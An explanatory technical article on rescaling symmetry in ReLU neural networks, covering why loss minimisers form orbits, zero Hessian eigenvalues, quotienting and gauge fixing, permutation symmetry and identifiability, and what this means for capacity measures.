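# Rescaling symmetry in neural networks: non-unique loss minimisers and what they mean for capacity measures

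## What happens when a hidden unit's incoming weights grow and its outgoing weights shrink?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. In many common networks, infinitely many settings of the weights give exactly the same function. One way to get from one such setting to another is rescaling, which multiplies the weights leading into a unit inside the network by some positive number and divides the weights leading out of it by the same number. Rescaling matters because researchers have often tried to explain why networks work on new data by measuring how large the weights are, or how quickly performance drops when the weights change slightly. Rescaling changes those measurements without changing any of the network's predictions.

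### Networks, losses and capacity

A feed-forward network is a collection of units joined by one-way connections that never loop back. The input units hold the data, for instance the brightness of each pixel in an image. The output units hold the answer, for instance one score per possible label. Everything in between is a hidden unit, and every connection carries a weight. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, write the value $o(h)$ of a hidden unit $h$ as

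$$o(h) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{a \to h} w(a \to h)\, o(a)\Big).$$

The hidden unit $h$ multiplies the value of each unit that feeds it by the weight on the connection, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function $\sigma$, the activation function. An output unit computes the same kind of sum but doesn't apply $\sigma$. Units usually have a bias, a constant added to the sum before $\sigma$ is applied. A bias is equivalent to the weight on a connection from an extra input whose value is always 1, so it needs no special treatment.

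The most important activation here is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$. It leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

Training means choosing weights $w$ that make the network fit a set of $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$. Write $p_i(w)$ for the penalty on example $i$, which is large when the network's answer is wrong or unconfident. The training loss is the average penalty,

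$$L(w) = \frac{p_1(w) + p_2(w) + \cdots + p_n(w)}{n},$$

and a weight vector at which it reaches its lowest value is a minimiser. The usual training method is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does this with a few examples at a time.

A network can easily reach a low training loss by memorising, so people care about the test error, the share of mistakes on examples not used in training. The difference between test and training performance is the generalisation gap. A capacity measure is a number, computed from a network or a whole class of networks, that is meant to bound or predict this gap. The most obvious one is the number of weights. A subtler one is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random labels on a given sample. It typically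 scales as $\sqrt{C/m}$, where $m$ is the number of examples and $C$ is the effective capacity of the class, so quadrupling the data halves the complexity.

### One unit

Take the smallest network with a hidden unit in it: one input, one ReLU, one output, no bias.

$$f(x) = v \cdot \max(0, ux)$$

With $(u, v) = (2, 3)$ and $x = 1$, the hidden unit has value 2 and the output is 6. With $(u, v) = (20, 0.3)$, the hidden unit has value 20 and the output is again 6. The two networks compute the same function, since both output $6x$ for positive $x$ and 0 for negative $x$. Yet the sum of squared weights, a very common measure of a network's size, is 13 for the first and 400.09 for the second.

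This follows from the positive homogeneity of ReLU: $\sigma(cz) = c\,\sigma(z)$ for every $c > 0$. If $z$ is positive, both sides equal $cz$, and otherwise both are 0. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) explain this geometrically in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*. The graph of ReLU consists of two straight pieces, and multiplying the input by a positive number never moves a unit from one piece to the other.

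The general definition that the rest of this subject leans on is in a survey chapter by Neyshabur, Tomioka and colleagues (2017), in *Geometry of Optimization and Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*. For a hidden unit $h$ and a constant $c > 0$, the rescaling map $\rho_{c,h}$ turns weights $w$ into new weights $\tilde w$:

$$\tilde w(a \to b) = \begin{cases} c \cdot w(a \to b) & \text{if } b = h,\\ w(a \to b)/c & \text{if } a = h,\\ w(a \to b) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

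The map does not change the network's function. Let $z$ be the sum arriving at $h$ under the old weights. The map changes nothing upstream of $h$, so the units feeding $h$ keep their values. Their weights into $h$ are now $c$ times larger, so the sum arriving at $h$ is $cz$. By homogeneity, the value of $h$ is $\sigma(cz) = c\,\sigma(z)$. Any unit $k$ that $h$ feeds now receives $\frac{w(h \to k)}{c} \cdot c\,\sigma(z)$ from $h$, which equals the $w(h \to k)\,\sigma(z)$ it received before. So every unit after $h$, including the outputs, keeps its old value.

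That argument doesn't depend on the data, so the two networks give the same output on every input, including inputs outside the training and test sets. The 2017 chapter calls two weight vectors rescaling-equivalent when a sequence of these maps turns one into the other.

The factor $c$ must be positive. It can't be zero because the map divides by $c$, and it can't be negative because ReLU keeps positive inputs but sets negative ones to zero. In the example, flipping both signs to $(-2, -3)$ changes the output from 6 to 0 at $x = 1$ and from 0 to $-6$ at $x = -1$.

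The bias has to scale too, which is easy to forget when a program stores weights and biases in separate arrays. If the unit has a bias of $-1$, then $f(x) = 3 \max(0, 2x - 1)$ and $f(1) = 3$. Scaling only the two weights gives $0.3 \max(0, 20x - 1)$, which is 5.7 at $x = 1$. It also moves the kink in the graph, where the unit switches on, from $x = 0.5$ to $x = 0.05$. Scaling the bias to $-10$ as well moves the kink back and returns the output at $x = 1$ to 3. The biases of later units do not change.

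### Every unit at once

Each hidden unit can have its own factor. Write $\lambda_h > 0$ for the factor of unit $h$, and set $\lambda = 1$ for inputs and outputs, which have to keep their meaning. The weight from unit $a$ to unit $b$ leads into $b$, so it gets multiplied by $\lambda_b$. It also leads out of $a$, so it gets divided by $\lambda_a$. Altogether

$$\tilde w(a \to b) = \frac{\lambda_b}{\lambda_a}\, w(a \to b).$$

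Suppose an input feeds one hidden unit, which feeds another, which feeds the output, with weights 2, 3 and 5. Choose factors 10 and 4 for the two hidden units. The weights become 20, 1.2 and 1.25. Their product is 30 before and after, because each $\lambda$ appears once on top and once underneath along the route. (The path norm, a way of measuring a network's size, relies on this cancellation.)

For a network with one hidden layer, Terin (2026), in *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, puts the rescaling factors in a diagonal matrix $D$ and writes the change as $W_1 \to DW_1$, $b_1 \to Db_1$, $W_2 \to W_2D^{-1}$, with $b_2$ unchanged. Terin also checked numerically that this preserves the output of a trained network with 20 ReLU units. Across 200 random choices of the factors, the average change in the output never exceeded about $10^{-17}$, which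 is rounding error.

But the factors can't always be chosen freely, because many architectures force certain weights to be equal and a rescaling must keep them equal. Neyshabur's doctoral thesis, *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2017), works this out for recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every time step of a sequence. Each hidden unit still has its own factor, but that factor must be the same at every step. The weight from unit $k$ to unit $j$ of the same layer, one step later, is multiplied by $\lambda_j/\lambda_k$, so a unit's connection to itself doesn't change. Neyshabur proves that a ReLU recurrent network allows no other unit-by-unit rescalings.

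The same reasoning applies to convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides one small filter across the whole image to produce a grid of values called a channel. Every position in the channel uses the same filter, so the whole channel shares one scaling factor. Max-pooling, which replaces a patch of values with the largest of them, preserves the symmetry because each patch lies within one channel, and scaling all its values by the same factor scales their maximum by that factor too.

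Residual connections, which add a layer's values directly to those of a later layer, are more restrictive. Each is in effect a connection whose weight is fixed at 1, so $\lambda_b/\lambda_a$ must be 1 and the two ends need equal factors. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, impose the same condition on layers joined by a chain of residual connections.

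### Which networks have the symmetry

Whether the two changes cancel depends on the activation function. The table shows the output of the same one-unit network at $x = 1$ for the weight pairs above, (2, 3) and (20, 0.3), with different activations. The last column lists the factors by which we can multiply the incoming weights and still recover the original output exactly, for every input, by rescaling the outgoing weights.

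| Activation | Output with (2, 3) | Output with (20, 0.3) | Factors that can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 6 | 6 | any positive number |
| Leaky ReLU | 6 | 6 | any positive number |
| Squared ReLU | 12 | 120 | any positive number, with a different correction |
| GELU | 5.86 | 6.00 | only 1 |
| SiLU | 5.28 | 6.00 | only 1 |
| tanh | 2.89 | 0.30 | 1 and −1 |
| Logistic sigmoid | 2.64 | 0.30 | only 1 |

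Leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, and it is homogeneous for the same reason as ReLU. Squared ReLU also has a rescaling symmetry, although it appears to fail in the table. Scaling its input by $c$ scales its output by $c^2$, so the outgoing weight has to shrink by a factor of $c^2$, and the pair (20, 0.03) does give 12. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) treats the general case, in which an activation is homogeneous of degree $\alpha$ and the outgoing weights scale by $c^{-\alpha}$.

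Tanh flattens out at $1$ and $-1$, so making a large input ten times larger barely affects the output, and dividing the outgoing weight by ten then makes the unit's contribution about ten times smaller. Tanh does have a sign-flip symmetry. It is an odd function, $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, so reversing the sign of both the incoming and the outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output.

GELU and SiLU are smooth relatives of ReLU. SiLU is $z \cdot s(z)$, where $s$ is the logistic function, which increases from 0 to 1; GELU has the same form with the cumulative normal distribution in place of $s$. Kozyra and Bronstein (2026), in *Interfaces and Modules*, note that neither allows any scaling factor except 1. For SiLU, $\sigma(cz) = c\,\sigma(z)$ means that $cz \cdot s(cz) = cz \cdot s(z)$, and since $s$ is strictly increasing, this can hold for all $z$ only if $c = 1$.

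GELU and SiLU have the rescaling symmetry approximately when the incoming weights grow, but much less so when they shrink. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) shows that both are asymptotically homogeneous, meaning that they behave like ReLU far from zero. Growing the incoming weights pushes a unit into that region, and the error stays modest (5.28 against 6.00 in the table). Shrinking them pushes the unit towards zero, where SiLU is close to the straight line $z/2$ and barely behaves like a ReLU. With the pair (0.2, 30), the SiLU network therefore outputs 3.30. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) presents a method for rescaling ReLU networks and also tests it on GELU and SiLU networks with two to nine layers. In those tests, rescaling at initialisation preserved the function only approximately, and without an added constraint it could produce undefined numbers in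 the GELU networks.

Godfrey and colleagues asked which invertible matrices can be applied to a layer before the activation and have an equivalent matrix after it, so that later weights can undo the change. For ReLU, the only such matrices are positive rescalings, permutations of the units, and combinations of the two. In a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, they multiplied one layer's weights by a random matrix, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the rest for 50 epochs. The network lost much less accuracy when the matrix came from the permitted set than when it was a random rotation.

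Two linear layers with no activation between them have a larger symmetry than rescaling. They compute $W_2W_1x$, and for any invertible matrix $G$ the weights $W_2G^{-1}$ and $GW_1$ compute the same thing. Rescaling is the special case where $G$ is diagonal with positive entries. Transformers, the architecture of most language models, have this larger symmetry in their attention layers, which compare a "query" vector with a "key" vector to decide how strongly one piece of the input should draw on another. In the standard design, the query and key weights matter only through the product $W_Q^\top W_K$, so $W_K$ can become $GW_K$ if $W_Q$ becomes $G^{-\top}W_Q$. For query and key vectors of length 64, $G$ has 4,096 free entries per attention head, compared with 64 for rescaling alone. The value and output weights of each head have a matrix symmetry of the same kind.

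Transformers also contain ordinary feed-forward layers. When those use GELU, rescaling changes the function, and *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), a study of optimisers, leaves them out of its list of symmetries for that reason. One might expect the same of SiLU. But Llama-style language models use SiLU inside a gated layer called SwiGLU,

$$W_2\big[\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big],$$

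where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. The second branch, $W_{\text{up}}x$, never passes through an activation. Multiply a row of $W_{\text{up}}$ by $c$, divide the matching column of $W_2$ by $c$, leave the gate alone, and the output is exactly the same. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) contains a channel-by-channel proof, with the bias of the up branch scaling too if there is one. Here $c$ can even be negative: *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) states the symmetry for any invertible diagonal matrix. So an exact rescaling symmetry survives in these models even though their activation function, taken by itself, has none.

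With batch normalisation, a unit's incoming weights can be scaled without changing its outgoing weights. Batch normalisation takes the unit's weighted sum before the activation, subtracts the average of that sum over a batch of examples, and divides by the standard deviation. Multiplying the incoming weights by 10 multiplies the sum, its average and its standard deviation by 10, so the result stays the same. Real implementations add a tiny constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the invariance very slightly inexact. Layer normalisation computes the average and standard deviation across the units of a layer for a single example, so it cancels a factor common to the whole layer but not separate factors for separate units.

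### What the 2017 chapter was for

The 2017 chapter aimed to explain why large networks generalise at all, rather than to study symmetry. It appeared in *Why & When Deep Learning Works*, a collection from an Intel research institute. In the preface, Ronen (2017) writes that the general feeling at the time was that deep learning was "black magic". The chapter is separate from *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, another 2017 paper that Neyshabur led.

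The starting point is an experiment in which the authors trained increasingly wide networks with one hidden layer on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, without any explicit penalty on the weights. If the number of weights controlled capacity, test error should fall at first and then rise as the wider networks could memorise more of the training data. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to classify every training image correctly. Adding more units couldn't improve the fit, but test error kept falling, and it did not rise even when the network had more weights than there were training examples.

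Their explanation is implicit regularisation, a bias towards simpler solutions that comes from the training algorithm itself. By their account, most loss minimisers of a large network would overfit badly, but training somehow arrives at one that doesn't. The experiment is strong evidence against measuring capacity by counting weights, but much weaker evidence for any particular replacement. In the original paper, they said they did not know what the hidden notion of complexity was.

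The chapter condenses three papers, all presented in 2015. The width experiment comes from *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, a workshop paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations. *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, from the Conference on Learning Theory, concerns whether the size of the weights can bound capacity when their number cannot. The rescaling map, in the form given above, comes from Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015), in *Path-SGD*, a NIPS paper that proposes a training method unaffected by rescaling. A suspicion about gradient descent connects the three papers. If the training algorithm is what selects good solutions, then how it measures distance between weight vectors matters, and ordinary gradient descent uses Euclidean distance, by which (2, 3) and (20, 0.3) are far apart.

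## Why is the loss minimiser not unique, and what shape do the rescaled solutions form?

The weights affect the loss on each example only through the network's output. Rescaling leaves every output unchanged, so it also leaves the training loss unchanged, whatever the training data. That is, $L(\rho_{c,h}(w)) = L(w)$ for every hidden unit $h$ and every $c > 0$.

The orbit of $w$ is the set of all weight vectors rescaling-equivalent to $w$. If $w$ is a minimiser, every other point on its orbit has the same loss, which is the lowest possible, so those points are minimisers too. A solution set can contain many orbits, but never just part of one. (This needs a loss that depends on the answers alone. People often add a penalty on the size of the weights as well, and that penalty does change along an orbit.)

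### The curve uv = 1

Take the one-unit network $f(x) = v \cdot \max(0, ux)$ and train it on a single example, $x = 1$ and $y = 1$, with half the squared error as the penalty. If $u$ is positive, the loss is

$$L(u, v) = \tfrac{1}{2}(uv - 1)^2.$$

If $u$ is zero or negative, the unit is off, so the output is 0 and the loss is ½ for every $v$. The minimisers are therefore exactly the points with $u > 0$ and $uv = 1$.

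With $u$ on the horizontal axis and $v$ on the vertical axis, these points form one branch of a hyperbola, which passes through (1, 1) and extends to infinity in both directions. It approaches the horizontal axis through (10, 0.1) and (100, 0.01), and the vertical axis through (0.1, 10) and (0.01, 100), but never touches either. The other branch, through (−1, −1), contains no solutions because $u$ is negative there.

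The whole curve is a single orbit, because multiplying $u$ by $c$ and dividing $v$ by $c$ moves a point along it. The pairs (2, 3) and (20, 0.3) lie on another orbit, $uv = 6$, where the loss is 12.5 everywhere. The loss surface therefore has a valley with a level but curved floor, so the average of two solutions can lie off the floor. For example, the average of (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) is (5.05, 5.05), which outputs about 25.5 instead of 1 and has a loss of about 300.

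Taking logarithms removes the bend. On the solution curve $\log u + \log v = 0$, which is a straight line.

### The dimension of an orbit

Logarithms straighten out the orbits of larger networks too. With one factor $\lambda_h$ per hidden unit, and $\lambda = 1$ for inputs and outputs, each non-zero weight changes according to

$$\log|\tilde w(a \to b)| = \log|w(a \to b)| + \log\lambda_b - \log\lambda_a.$$

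Rescaling never changes the sign of a weight and keeps zero weights at zero, so these logarithms describe the orbit completely. As the $\log \lambda_h$ range over all real values, the right-hand side traces out a flat subspace, which is a line if there is one free factor, a plane if there are two, and so on. With $H$ hidden units, the dimension is at most $H$.

The orbit has dimension exactly $H$ unless different choices of the factors give the same weights. If a choice of factors leaves every weight unchanged, then $\lambda_a = \lambda_b$ at the two ends of every non-zero weight, so hidden units joined by non-zero weights must share one factor. If such a group also has a non-zero connection to an input or an output, its shared factor must be 1. (A non-zero bias counts as a connection to an input.) So if every group has such a connection, only setting every factor to 1 leaves the weights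 unchanged, and the orbit has dimension $H$.

Each group of hidden units that is cut off from both the inputs and the outputs reduces the dimension of the set of rescaled solutions by one. Suppose the only non-zero weight on two hidden units is a weight of 3 from one to the other. Scaling both units by 10 multiplies that weight by 10 and divides it by 10, so nothing changes. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) proves that such exceptions have zero volume in the space of weights. Random initialisation will practically never produce one, but a procedure that deliberately sets weights to zero can.

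A network with 784 inputs (one per pixel of an MNIST image), 100 hidden ReLUs and 10 outputs has 79,510 parameters: 78,400 weights into the hidden layer, 100 hidden biases, 1,000 weights into the outputs and 10 output biases. Its orbits have dimension 100, as long as every hidden unit has at least one non-zero weight or bias. Each hidden unit adds 795 parameters and makes one direction redundant, so the redundant share is much smaller than in a network with one input and one output, where each unit adds only three parameters.

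A unit whose incoming or outgoing weights are all zero has an orbit of an unusual shape. In the one-unit network, the orbit of (5, 0) is the positive half of the horizontal axis. It still has dimension 1, but only one end goes to infinity, while the other approaches (0, 0) without reaching it. The point (0, 0) is an orbit by itself, of dimension 0, because rescaling leaves it unchanged. None of these points solves the one-example problem, since the network outputs 0 at all of them. But a wide network can fit its data perfectly even if a few of its units contribute nothing to the output, so its solution set can include orbits like these.

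### Gradients, zero curvature and large weights

The loss has no slope along an orbit. To turn this into a formula, differentiate $L(\rho_{c,h}(w)) = L(w)$ with respect to $c$ and set $c = 1$:

$$\sum_{a \to h} w(a \to h)\frac{\partial L}{\partial w(a \to h)} \;-\; \sum_{h \to b} w(h \to b)\frac{\partial L}{\partial w(h \to b)} = 0.$$

The left-hand side is the inner product of the gradient with a vector $t_h$, which contains the incoming weights of $h$, its negated outgoing weights, and zeros for all other weights. The weights start to move in the direction $t_h$ as $c$ grows from 1, so the gradient is perpendicular to the orbit. At (2, 3) in the one-unit example, the gradient is (15, 10) and $t$ is (2, −3), so their inner product is 30 − 30 = 0.

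Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, derive this as a special case of a rule for any smooth symmetry of the loss. It holds for any dataset and throughout training, not just at a solution. It requires only that the derivatives exist, which they may not when an example falls exactly on the kink of a ReLU.

Differentiating once more, this time with respect to the weights, gives a statement about curvature. Let $T_h$ be the diagonal matrix with 1 for each incoming weight of $h$, −1 for each outgoing weight and 0 elsewhere, so that $t_h = T_h w$. Then

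$$\nabla^2 L(w)\, t_h = -\,T_h \nabla L(w),$$

where $\nabla^2 L$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. At a minimiser the gradient is zero, so the right-hand side vanishes and $t_h$ is an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue zero. An orbit of dimension $d$ has $d$ independent directions of this kind, so the Hessian has at least $d$ zero eigenvalues. In the 784–100–10 network, that is normally at least 100 out of 79,510.

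On the curve $uv = 1$, the Hessian is

$$\begin{pmatrix} v^2 & 1 \\ 1 & u^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0 and $u^2 + v^2$. (The second one changes along the orbit, which causes trouble for attempts to measure how flat a minimum is.) Away from a minimiser the zero eigenvalue can disappear. At (2, 3) the Hessian has rows (9, 11) and (11, 4), and it turns (2, −3) into (−15, 10). The loss is still constant along the orbit there, but the orbit curves, so a straight line in the direction $t$ soon leaves it.

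Rescaling guarantees only a minimum number of zero eigenvalues. Other kinds of redundancy can add more, but sometimes rescaling accounts for all of them. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, counted the independent ways the outputs of nine architectures could change when the weights changed slightly. For ReLU and leaky ReLU networks, the count always equalled the number of parameters minus the number of free rescaling factors. It was 457 for a network with 497 parameters and 40 hidden units. With an activation that clips its input to between −1 and 1, and inputs that reached both limits, the count was the full 497. If the training labels had been the 497-parameter ReLU network's own outputs, the squared-error Hessian would have had exactly 40 zero eigenvalues. But Deng and colleagues used eight times as many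 inputs as parameters, and a network with less data can easily have more flat directions.

Flat directions also mean that minimisers are never isolated, except when all the hidden units have only zero weights. If some hidden unit in a minimiser has a non-zero incoming weight, rescaling that unit by $c = 1.001$ gives another minimiser very close by, and $c = 1{,}000{,}000$ gives one with enormous weights. So the usual calculus test for a strict minimum, that all the eigenvalues of the Hessian are positive, always fails at such a minimiser.

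The weights on the curve $uv = 1$ can be arbitrarily large, but $u^2 + v^2$ is never less than $2uv = 2$, and it equals 2 at $(1, 1)$. The sum of squared weights at a solution can therefore be any number from 2 upwards.

### A loss with no minimiser

Everything above about minimisers assumes that one exists. With the most common loss for classification, there often isn't one.

A classifier gives each of $k$ labels a score $s_i$. If the correct label is $y$, the cross-entropy loss on that example is

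$$\ell = \ln \sum_{i=1}^{k} \exp(s_i - s_y).$$

The correct label contributes $\exp(0) = 1$ to the sum and every other label contributes something positive, so the loss is always above zero. Suppose the data are separable, meaning that some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly. Multiplying the output layer's weights and biases by 10 or 100 then widens every gap between the correct score and the others. This isn't a rescaling, because it changes the scores. With two labels, a gap of 1 gives a loss of 0.313, a gap of 10 gives about 0.000045, and a gap of 100 gives about $4 \times 10^{-44}$. The loss approaches zero but no finite weights reach it, so the solution set is empty.

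Neyshabur and colleagues ran into this in their 2017 chapter, because they wanted to say that their networks reached a global minimum. They replaced the exponential in the formula by

$$g(z) = \begin{cases} \exp(z) & \text{if } z \ge -11,\\ \exp(-11)\,\max(0,\, z + 13)^2/4 & \text{if } z < -11.\end{cases}$$

The two pieces meet at −11 with the same value and slope, and the second reaches zero at −13 and stays at zero below that. The loss on an example is therefore exactly zero once the correct score exceeds every other score by at least 13, which is possible with finite weights. Truncation changes the loss on any example by at most $0.000003k$, which is negligible in practice. With this truncated loss, a network that can classify every training example correctly does have minimisers, and every point on a minimiser's orbit is also a minimiser.

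Without the truncation, the loss is still constant on every orbit and the gradient is still perpendicular to the orbit, because neither fact requires a minimiser. The Hessian's zero eigenvalues, however, become only approximately zero. By the formula for $\nabla^2 L(w)\,t_h$, the norm of this vector is at most that of the gradient. So late in training, when the gradient is tiny, the curvature along the orbit is tiny too, unless $t_h$ is itself very short.

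### Treating an orbit as one point

Quotienting means treating each orbit as a single point. A quantity is well defined on the quotient space only if it is constant on every orbit. The training loss and the network's predictions are, but the sum of squared weights isn't. Since a typical orbit has dimension $H$, the quotient space for a network with $S$ parameters has dimension $S - H$, which is 79,410 for the 784–100–10 network.

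A small example in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* shows what the remaining dimensions do. The network has one input, two hidden ReLUs and a ReLU at the output, with seven parameters in all:

$$f(x) = \sigma\big(\sigma(2x - 5) + \sigma(-x + 4) + 1\big).$$

Its graph has three straight pieces, with slopes −1, 1 and 2, which meet at $x = 2.5$ and $x = 4$. The middle slope is always the sum of the outer two, because both hidden units are active there. Five numbers are therefore enough to describe such a graph: the two outer slopes, the positions of the two bends, and a height. This equals the number of parameters, seven, minus the number of hidden units, two.

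Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* that if the input layer and every hidden layer have at least two units, the largest number of independent ways in which small weight changes can alter the function is exactly $S - H$. Some weight vectors allow fewer because they have other kinds of redundancy.

Quotienting makes the space of solutions much simpler, but it does little to explain why large networks generalise. Deng and colleagues study the covering number, the number of functions needed to have one within a distance $\varepsilon$ of every function the network can compute with weights up to some fixed size. They prove that as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this number grows like $\varepsilon^{-(S-H)}$, whereas the standard argument only gives an upper bound of $\varepsilon^{-S}$. Their result covers networks with a single output. For a 784–100–1 network,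 it reduces the exponent from 78,601 to 78,501, or by about 0.13%. The ten-output network still has 79,410 dimensions after quotienting, more than the 50,000 MNIST images that Neyshabur and colleagues trained on.

### Choosing one point from each orbit

The alternative to quotienting is gauge fixing, which means choosing one representative from each orbit. Terin takes the name from physics, where many field configurations can describe the same physical state and a convention selects one.

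A simple convention gives every hidden unit an incoming weight vector, bias included, of Euclidean norm 1. Working layer by layer from the first hidden layer, we divide each unit's incoming weights by their norm and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number. One pass is enough, because normalising a unit changes the incoming weights only of units in later layers. The pairs (2, 3) and (20, 0.3) both become (1, 6). For the chain of weights 2, 3 and 5 through two hidden units, the first step gives 1, 6 and 5 and the second gives 1, 1 and 30. The rescaled chain 20, 1.2 and 1.25 also becomes 1, 1 and 30. Neyshabur and colleagues call a network balanced when its units have incoming weights of roughly equal norm, so this convention picks a perfectly balanced network from each orbit. It fails for a unit whose incoming weights are all zero, because no positive factor can change their norm from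 0 to 1.

Terin prefers to make the incoming and outgoing norms of each unit equal. In a network with one hidden layer, if these norms are $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$, the factor that does this is $c = \sqrt{n_{\text{out}}/n_{\text{in}}}$, which turns (2, 3) into roughly (2.45, 2.45). Both norms must be non-zero. Terin adds a penalty to the training loss rather than imposing the condition outright. The penalty is the average over hidden units of $(\log n_{\text{in}} - \log n_{\text{out}})^2$. Every orbit of solutions without degenerate units has a point where this penalty is zero, so in principle it needn't make the fit any worse. On the curve $uv = 1$ it selects (1, 1). By contrast, weight decay, the usual penalty on the sum of squared weights, can change the function. Adding $0.05(u^2 + v^2)$ to the one-example loss moves the minimum to a point where $uv = 0.9$.

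The penalty also affects training. In Terin's experiments on a small regression problem, the average validation error was 0.5156 with a weak penalty and 0.5169 with no penalty, a gap much smaller than the variation between random seeds. A penalty ten times stronger raised the error to 0.63, with large differences between seeds.

Choosing representatives of several networks together can also be useful. Deng and colleagues trained pairs of convolutional networks on separate sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, rescaled each network to bring the two as close together as possible, and then averaged their weights. Rescaling alone helped little, and the averaged network was still far worse than the originals. Putting the hidden channels in matching order solved most of the problem, and adding rescaling then reduced the averaged network's test loss further in all five runs.

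Using gauge fixing to measure a network's size is problematic because different conventions can rank the same networks differently. Suppose networks A and B each have one hidden unit for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. A computes $3\max(0, x) + 3\max(0, -x)$, and B computes $5\max(0, x) + 0.5\max(0, -x)$. If we rescale each unit so that its incoming weight has size 1, the sum of squared weights is 20 for A and 27.25 for B, so A looks smaller. If we instead make each unit's incoming and outgoing weights equal in size, the sum is 12 for A and 11 for B, so B looks smaller.

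## Which other changes to the weights leave the function or the training loss unchanged?

Reordering the hidden units, like rescaling, preserves a network's output on every possible input. For some weight settings, these are the only changes that do. Many more changes preserve only the loss on the training data, and a network changed in this way can make different predictions on new data.

### Reordering the hidden units

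Swapping the incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights of two hidden units in the same layer leaves the network's output unchanged, because every later unit adds up the same numbers in a different order. For example, a network with incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weights (3, 5) computes $3\max(0, x) + 5\max(0, -x)$, and so does the network with incoming weights (−1, 1) and outgoing weights (5, 3). This permutation symmetry only requires the units of a layer to share an activation function, as Zhao and colleagues point out, so tanh and GELU networks have it too.

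Permutations are discrete, so they add copies of each minimiser to the solution set but no dimensions. A layer of 100 hidden units has 100! orderings, or about $9 \times 10^{157}$. If no two units have proportional incoming weights, each ordering of a minimiser lies on a separate rescaling orbit. This is why Deng and colleagues had to match the channels of two networks before averaging their weights.

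### When rescaling and permutation are the only redundancies

A weight setting is identifiable if every other setting of the same architecture that computes the same function differs from it only by rescaling and permutation.

With one hidden layer, almost every setting is identifiable. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) covers the exceptions too, which Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, trace to groups of units that combine into a linear function. For example, if $\sigma$ is ReLU,

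$$\sigma(x) - \sigma(x-1) = 1 + \sigma(-x) - \sigma(1-x).$$

Both sides are 0 up to $x = 0$, rise to 1 at $x = 1$ and stay there. The incoming weights are positive on the left and negative on the right, so no rescaling or permutation turns one network into the other. The two sides are equal only because the outgoing weights 1 and −1 cancel exactly. If the second were −0.9, reversing both units would make the slopes of the two sides differ by 0.1.

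In deeper networks, the basic idea is to infer the weights from the creases in the function. Each hidden unit has a boundary in the space of inputs, where its input sum is zero and the unit switches on or off. For a unit in the first hidden layer, the boundary is flat, and its position and tilt determine the incoming weights and bias up to a common factor. The boundary of a second-layer unit $k$ bends where it crosses the boundary of a first-layer unit $j$, because the term $w(j \to k)\,o(j)$ enters the sum there. The size of the bend shows how large that weight is compared with the other weights into $k$, but there is no bend if the two boundaries never cross.

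Rolnick and Kording turned this into a theorem and an algorithm in 2020. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) restates the three conditions. The boundaries must cross in general position, with no accidental coincidences; the boundaries of any two units in adjacent layers must cross somewhere; and each linear piece of the function must correspond to a single pattern of active and inactive units, at least near the crossings. If all three hold, the setting is identifiable, and the algorithm recovers the weights up to rescaling and permutation.

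Other theorems concern which architectures have identifiable settings at all. Phuong and Lampert proved in 2020 that such settings occupy a positive volume of weight space if the layers never get wider from input to output and the input and hidden layers each have at least two units, as in the 784–100–10 network. Grigsby and colleagues proved a similar result for networks whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input. Neither result covers, for instance, a network with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 1,000, 100 and 100 units. In 2026, Grillo and Montúfar extended the result to every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer. Their theorem is also stronger than Phuong and Lampert's, which compares an identifiable setting only with generic settings, those without exact coincidences among the weights.

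A positive volume can still be a tiny fraction of the space, so none of these theorems implies that a typical deep network is identifiable. Removing unnecessary units doesn't guarantee identifiability either. Grillo and Montúfar construct a positive volume of weight settings for which no smaller subnetwork could compute the same function. These weights can still vary continuously, in ways other than rescaling, without changing the function.

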